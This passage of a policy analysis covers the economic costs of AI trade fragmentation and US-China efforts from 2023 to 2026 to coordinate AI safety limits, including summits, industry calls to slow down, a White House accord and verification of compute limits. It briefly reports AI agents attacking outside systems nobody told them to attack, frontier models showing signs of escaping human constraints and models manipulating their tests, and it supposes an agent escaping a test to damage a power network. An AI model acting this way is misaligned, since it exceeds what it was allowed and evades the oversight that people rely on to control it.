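| China, United States | No | −0.6% | −0.4% | +0.1% | 0.0% | +0.4% |
| China, United States | Yes | −1.4% | −0.7% | −2.0% | −3.3% | +0.8% |
| China, OECD countries | No | −2.8% | −0.3% | −2.9% | −0.9% | +0.3% |
| China, OECD countries | Yes | −3.9% | −0.3% | −3.0% | −0.5% | +0.3% |
| China, United States, Germany | No | −0.9% | −0.4% | +0.5% | −2.0% | +0.6% |
| China, United States, Germany | Yes | −2.0% | −0.9% | −2.3% | −2.7% | +1.2% |

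In these estimates, a dispute between China and the United States costs Germany nothing unless Germany has to choose a side, in which case it loses more than either country. Mexico gains because it sells mostly to the United States and faces less competition there. China loses most in a dispute with the whole OECD, because only four small countries trade more with China than with the OECD. If these estimates are right, rules that force third countries to choose between American and Chinese technology could cost more than the original dispute.

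The study is a poor guide to AI, however. Its high-tech sectors are electronics and machinery, and transport equipment, so they include cars but not software, cloud computing or AI models. It also treats all electronics and machinery as equally replaceable, with imports falling by about 2.6 percent when their cost rises by 1 percent, but an importer can find another supplier of washing machines much more easily than one of the best AI chips.

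### The gains from AI that countries could miss

The WTO's *World Trade Report 2025* projects that AI will raise world trade by 34 to 37 percent and world GDP by 12 to 13 percent by 2040, compared with a world without AI's advances. *Harnessing AI for inclusive growth*, by Bacchetta, Bekkers and colleagues, calls these projections optimistic because they draw on recent studies with higher forecasts for productivity gains and cuts in trade costs.

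The four scenarios differ in how far poorer countries catch up. If they do not catch up in digital technology, AI raises incomes by 14 percent in high-income countries and 8 percent in low-income ones. Better digital infrastructure raises the low-income figure to 11 percent, and combining it with wide use of AI raises the figure to 15 percent. The world total hardly changes, because low-income countries are a small part of the world economy.

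The seven-point difference for low-income countries suggests how much a poor country could miss out on if it cannot get the technology. It is not an estimate of what fragmentation costs, because none of the scenarios adds a trade barrier. Even with open access to foreign models, a poor country could miss the gains because it lacks electricity, internet connections or trained staff.

Trade may also help ideas about AI spread. The WTO found that when trade in services delivered online is 10 percent higher, AI patents cite foreign inventions 2.6 percent more often. This is only a correlation, and countries with strong AI industries probably both trade more and cite each other more. But it fits the IMF's finding that foreign research raises productivity at home.

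### Who would pay

The OECD/WTO study estimates that closing all data flows would reduce GDP by about 5.3 percent in high-income countries and 2.5 percent in low-income ones. Low-income countries would lose less because many either have no data rules, and so little trust to lose, or already bear the cost of strict rules. For the same reason, they would gain more from safeguards, which would add about 5 percent to their GDP, compared with 0.5 percent in high-income countries. A split into blocs would cost upper-middle-income countries the most, at 1.2 percent of GDP, while lower-middle-income countries would gain 0.2 percent because many belong to neither bloc. The study's regional figures are less reliable because they show losses from closure of about 6 to 11 percent in every region, which cannot average out to the global figure of 4.5 percent.

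IMF staff, by contrast, looked at trade in general and concluded that low-income countries and poorer consumers in rich countries would suffer most if trade links broke down, according to Daily Sabah's *Fragmentation could cost global economy up to 7% of GDP*. The two findings are compatible because poor households everywhere depend on cheap imported goods, while rich economies depend more on moving data.

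Small companies are likely to suffer more than large ones. Answers to the OECD and WTO questionnaire suggest that about half the cost of complying with rules on data transfers is fixed, regardless of a company's sales. A fixed cost of $100,000 is 1 percent of revenue for a company with sales of $10 million, but 0.001 percent for one with sales of $10 billion. About one in nine of the companies surveyed had limited its services, left a market or significantly changed how it operated because of the rules, and the share might have been higher with more small companies in the sample.

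Small companies are also less likely than large ones to use AI (41 percent compared with over 60 percent in a 2025 survey by the WTO and the International Chamber of Commerce). If incompatible rules made AI services more expensive to sell abroad, large companies could spread the cost over more customers, and the gap would probably widen.

### Why the estimates differ

In 2023 IMF staff gathered estimates of what fragmentation might cost. According to The Standard's *IMF warns of fragmentation risk*, these ranged from 0.2 percent of world GDP for a limited split to up to 7 percent for a severe one, and some countries could lose 8 to 12 percent if technology also decoupled. *The Price of De-Risking* (Cerdeiro, Kamali and colleagues, 2024) models China and the OECD countries reducing their dependence on each other until trade is only as integrated as it was in 2000.

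| What the model restricts | Estimated loss of GDP |
|---|---|
| Data flows between two blocs | 0.9% worldwide |
| Trade between China and the OECD, replaced by imports from friendly countries | Up to 1.8% worldwide |
| Trade between China and the OECD, replaced by domestic production | 4.5% worldwide |
| Data flows between all countries | 4.5% worldwide |
| Nearly all high-tech trade between rival hubs | About 5% in many countries |
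| Trade in general, in a severe split | Up to 7% worldwide |

The estimates differ mostly because the models restrict different things to different degrees. The bloc scenario for data gives a low figure because it leaves tariffs and other trade barriers unchanged, and because data rules already differed so much that a split would change less. The two estimates of 4.5 percent match by coincidence. Adding the losses together would count some of them twice, because a company that had lost its Chinese customers to a trade barrier would not lose them again to a data rule.

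How easily companies can find substitutes matters almost as much. Buying from friendly countries costs less than half as much as making everything at home, since companies can still choose among many foreign suppliers. Replacing a supplier takes time, so a sudden split would cost more in its first years than a gradual one.

No one has observed divisions on this scale, so little evidence exists to check the simulations against. Economists who studied environmental rules already in force found only small effects on trade. The data barriers that governments added between 2023 and 2026 were much narrower than a complete split into blocs, and China relaxed some of its own. These barriers have probably cost well below 1 percent of world GDP so far.

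### What the models leave out

The models may overstate some losses because they leave out the ways governments and companies adapt. Cerdeiro and colleagues did not include industrial policies to replace lost technology, such as China's support for its own chipmakers. If those policies succeed, China will lose less than the model predicts, and American companies may lose customers permanently. The OECD and WTO model leaves out economies of scale and network effects, which make a service cheaper or more useful as more people use it. Supporters of protection rely on these effects when they argue that a sheltered industry can grow until it can compete abroad.

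Other omissions make the estimates too low. The IMF model leaves out the loss of foreign investment. It also leaves out incompatible technical standards, which would make a split hard to reverse. AI is almost absent from the data study, which uses 2017 trade data and a questionnaire that predates ChatGPT. The study cites a newer finding by the economists Ruiqi Sun and Daniel Trefler, which suggests that this gap matters. They found that adopting AI increased a digital service's foreign users tenfold, but that the effect was half as large in countries with strong restrictions on data flows.

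None of the models includes gains in security, the main reason governments give for restricting technology. They can therefore estimate the cost of a chip control in lost trade, but not whether the control was worth that cost.

The estimates also leave out AI safety. The WTO's report describes the risks of biological attacks and of AI beyond human control, but its simulations include neither. Adding them would require an estimate of how much a trade barrier changes the chance of a disaster, and experts disagree on whether a barrier would raise or lower it. A barrier might give a careful developer more time, or it might make a rival hurry.

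Suppose an AI disaster would destroy half of one year's world GDP. A change of 1.9 percentage points in its annual probability would then change the expected loss by about 0.94 percent of GDP a year, as much as the whole published loss from splitting data flows into blocs. If the split raised the risk by that amount, its total cost would be double the published figure, and if it lowered the risk by that amount, the benefit would offset the loss. For a disaster that destroyed a tenth of a year's GDP, the probability would have to change by 9.4 points to have the same effect.

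## Attempts to agree on common limits, 2023 to December 2026

Governments and companies have used summits, voluntary promises, calls for a slowdown and talks between the United States and China to try to stop safety standards from falling together. By early December 2026, none of this had produced a limit on AI development that both countries had to obey. A weaker agreement can still help by changing the two-country game. It might reduce what a country gains from being lax while its rival is strict, give each side better information about the other, or build trust, meaning that each side thinks the other is more likely to be strict.

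### Summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The first AI safety summit took place in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. At later summits, the emphasis moved from preventing disasters to spreading the benefits of AI.

| Summit | Who signed | What they promised | How a breach would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | To cooperate on understanding the risks of frontier AI | No specific duty to breach |
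| Seoul, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20, including Zhipu from China | To publish a safety framework and hold back models they cannot make safe enough | A missing framework is obvious, but a model that is too dangerous may not be |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China but not the United States or Britain | To make AI inclusive, sustainable and trustworthy | No specific duty to breach |
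| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | To cooperate voluntarily on access to AI and its safe use | No specific duty to breach |

The Bletchley declaration is notable mainly because both American and Chinese officials signed its warning that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". If both governments believed this, each had less to gain from racing alone, but signing did not require them to do anything. Several Western governments and companies also agreed at Bletchley, without China, that governments should test powerful models before release. In April 2024 Politico reported that several leading companies had not given Britain's new safety institute early access to their models. The agreement had no procedure for reporting such failures, so this one became public through journalists.

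The Seoul commitments were more specific. Each company promised to set risk limits and not to develop or release a model whose risk it could not keep below them. By March 2025 METR had counted twelve companies with published frameworks, none of them Chinese. But each company sets its own limits and judges for itself whether a model exceeds them. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and nobody had the authority to decide whether it had also broken its Seoul commitment.

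The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement for nearly opposite reasons. British officials said that it dealt too little with national security and with how global governance would work in practice. Vice President Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. In a trust dilemma, such a speech does damage even if no rule changes, because it gives every other government a reason to doubt that the United States will be strict about safety.

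The United States did sign the declaration in New Delhi a year later, but the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The declaration had about three times as many signatories as the one at Bletchley, probably because it committed them to so little.

### Calls for a slowdown from inside the industry

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter, 1,171 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing frontier AI development. The letter had 1,134 signatures when it came out on 28 July, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). Signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. They wanted the option of a slowdown, not a slowdown itself, because they thought AI might soon automate AI research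 and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to control the results.

The letter binds nobody, but it is good evidence that some competitors would prefer joint restraint. Its signatories wrote that every company and country faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the letter helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. This matters in a trust dilemma because a company that privately wants to slow down will still race if it believes the others do not want to slow down. However, the signatories spoke for themselves, not their employers, and their views don't show what Chinese developers want.

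#### Amodei's September call

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further on 12 September and called for developers to improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems that nobody had told them to attack. In his view, slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Now he thought that an extra year or two of research on preventing misalignment could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

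1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same continuous access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of development, with help from governments because some of this coordination is legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

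Anthropic immediately committed itself to the first step. This step mostly provides information about what companies are doing, since evaluators inside a company could notice if it secretly sped up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, early detection makes restraint easier to sustain. The second step would change incentives, because a careless company could no longer profit from ignoring a limit that the others kept.

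Gibson's *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (2026) reported that leaders of other large AI companies supported the call within two days. Supporters included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). But each could support it safely, because none had to slow down unless the others did.

#### The November plan and its critics

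On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a possible law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would include compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and government power to block dangerous training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposed a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

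Such a law would change the incentives for American companies but not for Chinese ones. Zhipu's model trailed Mythos Preview in hacking by about five months. If Chinese developers did not wait as well, a single 90-day delay could use up three-fifths of a lead that size. This helps explain why Amodei wants to keep export controls on chips.

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The term means that companies shape rules to suit themselves, for example by making it too expensive for newcomers to compete. The suspicion is reasonable, since a limit on speed could help the leading companies stay ahead. But the plan is aimed at frontier developers, so it would burden Anthropic from the first day. Even if the charge is correct, the rules might still make AI safer, because a rule can serve both a company's interests and the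 public's.

Other critics think the plan is too weak. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's view that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower development. The American lead is much shorter than that, so a domestic slowdown could not be enough. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, American developers would resume, but only fast enough to stay ahead.

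An early pause would be a more convincing signal than a speech because the United States would have to sacrifice something. But it would also shorten the lead that American negotiators could offer to give up, and China might use the time to catch up. Which approach is better depends largely on how long it will take to prevent misalignment reliably, which nobody knows. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that a public campaign called Team Human is also demanding an international agreement to slow AI down.

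### The White House accord

President Trump chose a voluntary agreement instead. On 29 September 2026 he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is his administration's term for AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control and auditing that the accord recommends for companies with frontier models:

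1. Controls inside the company monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and models that break into outside systems.
2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

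The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord contains no penalties and creates no new legal duties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Amodei signed but said it was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text allows for later laws, which gives companies some reason to comply, since doing so might help them avoid stricter rules.

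The accord's main weakness is that auditors report to the company's own board. Unless an incident was serious enough for a state law to require a report, outsiders would probably hear of a breach only if the company, an auditor or an employee revealed it. The audits give rivals little reassurance because rivals cannot read them. The accord could still improve safety inside each company, because directors who have received a written warning cannot later claim ignorance. But it sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model the companies race as hard as before. The accord also includes no Chinese company.

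### Talks between the United States and China

Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. In May the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article republished by GCSP, a Geneva security institute. Before the next summit, officials discussed AI as part of trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Combining the subjects could make a deal easier, because one side could offer lower tariffs in return for restraint on AI. It could also tempt the governments to give up a safety measure for commercial gain.

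#### The September summit in Washington

Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September. The two governments agreed on a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, and on a channel for contacting each other about AI incidents. Their descriptions differ only in the dialogue's name. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports a White House statement that both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese list of results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), refers only to an "AI Dialogue". The difference is minor, but it suggests that claims about what both sides accepted need checking against both versions.

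The incident channel gives each side better information. If an American AI agent escaped a test and damaged a Chinese power network, a quick explanation might stop Chinese commanders from treating the damage as an attack. But Berkowitz notes that nobody has explained which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose. Without such a rule, it is hard to tell when silence would be a breach. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although analysts valued the working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating.

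Bessent expected more from the next meeting, and said in a speech on 10 November that the two countries would also exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A good test for dangerous behaviour can protect both rivals if both use it, like the American locks on nuclear weapons in the 1960s. Some tests would be harder to share, because a method for measuring how well a model can attack computer networks may also teach people how to make the model better at it.

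#### The November meeting in Shenzhen

The two sides' accounts differ more after the meeting on 19 November. The only line about AI in China's official summary, quoted by Thorbecke, calls on the two countries to communicate more, prevent security risks and keep AI "always under human control". Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

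The Chinese line describes what the countries should do, whereas Trump and Bessent described things already agreed. If Bessent is right, the leaders extended their countries' 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons to military AI more generally. Thorbecke calls this "the lowest imaginable bar". Such an agreement would still be worth having, since a machine's false alarm could start a war that neither side wanted. But an unwritten promise is easy to reinterpret, and this one doesn't limit how either country trains or releases civilian models.

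*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. They agreed to write an action plan for "strategic stability", the term used in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The plan could include common limits on AI, though neither government has said it will.

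### The American lead and the charge of containment

Trump's main aim has been to keep the United States ahead. Asked in September whether the industry should slow down, he said the country was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way, because whoever wins the AI race "wins". Soon after Xi's visit, he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, he also rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Rejecting global regulation does not strictly contradict what he said about Xi, because two countries can agree on guardrails without it.

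The best argument for Trump's position is that if the United States slowed down and China secretly did not, the United States might lose its lead in a technology that could decide a war. Later proof of Chinese cheating would not restore that lead. House Speaker Mike Johnson has also called losing the American edge a threat to national security. The argument is weaker if the winner of the race might lose control of its own AI, as Katzke and Futerman warn.

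Chinese critics think that American talk of safety is partly a way to hold China back. Xin Qiang of Fudan University said that governance should not become a tool to "lock in existing technological advantages", according to *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered Amodei's September call by condemning "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

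Amodei's terms support part of this charge. He wants democratic countries to slow down only as far as their lead allows, and to keep denying China advanced chips. From Beijing, this looks like a request that China stay behind permanently. But the terms don't show that he invented the danger to justify them. His plan would slow American companies first, which is hard to reconcile with an aim of containing China.

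Chinese officials and executives have also begun to describe the same danger. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese publication. According to Thorbecke, a safety policy that China released in September added loss of control to its list of risks. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, said that self-improving AI would require international cooperation.

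An essay does not bind the Chinese government, and officials could publish one to encourage Americans to slow down. But party officials read *Qiushi* for guidance, so it would be an odd place for a message meant only for foreigners. The essay gives the United States some reason to think it more likely that China would keep to strict rules.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, and that American efforts to get there first could provoke such a race. If so, the United States would be repeating its mistake over the missile gap. However, China's intentions are hard to observe, and a country only months behind could change its mind quickly.

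### What rival states could verify

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes a pact for rivals who expect each other to cheat. Wagman led work on risk at the Financial Action Task Force, an international body against money laundering. The two governments would agree in advance on warning signs rather than negotiate how fast AI may advance. Such signs might be AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, or models becoming better at manipulating their tests. When the signs appeared, both sides would slow or stop particular kinds of development. The governments could disagree about censorship and privacy as long as both wanted to avoid a catastrophe.

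A rival could check some parts of such a pact much more easily than others.

| What a rival would want to know | How well it could find out |
|---|---|
| Whether a country has built a very large computing centre | Well, from satellite images and electricity use |
| How many advanced chips a country has | Roughly, because few factories make them, though smugglers hide some |
| What a published open-weight model can do | Well, by testing a copy |
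| How much computing went into a training run | Only with inspectors or monitoring devices on site |
| What an unreleased model can do | Only with access to the model |
| Whether researchers have found a more efficient method | Poorly |
| Whether a person really approved a military decision | Poorly |

Computing power is the most promising thing to limit because it needs so much equipment. GCSP's article describes a rough consensus that the strictest rules should apply to models trained with at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations. A centre with 100,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, each doing about 400 trillion useful operations per second, would perform 10²⁶ operations in about a month. A hidden centre with 760 of them would need more than ten years. The larger centre would use as much electricity as a small city, so a country could not easily conceal it.

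A satellite cannot show, though, whether a centre's chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips could regularly record snapshots of a model during training, so that inspectors could repeat small parts of the training and check whether the results matched what the developer had declared. Such inspections would have to protect trade and military secrets, and both countries would have to trust the equipment.

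Computing limits also become less useful as methods improve, because developers can build an equally dangerous model with fewer operations. Rendall and colleagues write that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that experts often misjudge what it can do. They add that advanced AI might help monitor agreements, but a government would be unlikely to accept the findings of a system its rival had built.

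Even imperfect verification can deter cheating. Suppose that being lax against a strict rival is worth 4 points and joint strictness is worth 3. If the rival has a 50 percent chance of detecting a breach and can respond with a 4-point penalty, cheating brings an average of 4 − 0.5 × 4 = 2 points. A country that expects its rival to be strict then does better by keeping the agreement. The penalty could be a ban on chip sales or the end of the rival's own restraint. It must come early enough to matter, which is why Wagman wants to act on warning signs instead of waiting for a dangerous model to exist.

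Even this pact would need some trust. With cheating worth 2 points, the game is a trust dilemma, in which each side does better by being strict only if its rival is more than 50 percent likely to be strict. Stronger enforcement lowers that threshold. If the penalty were worth 8 points, cheating would gain nothing on average, and the threshold would fall to 25 percent. The incident channel could help build this initial trust if each side reports a few embarrassing accidents and the other finds that the reports are true.
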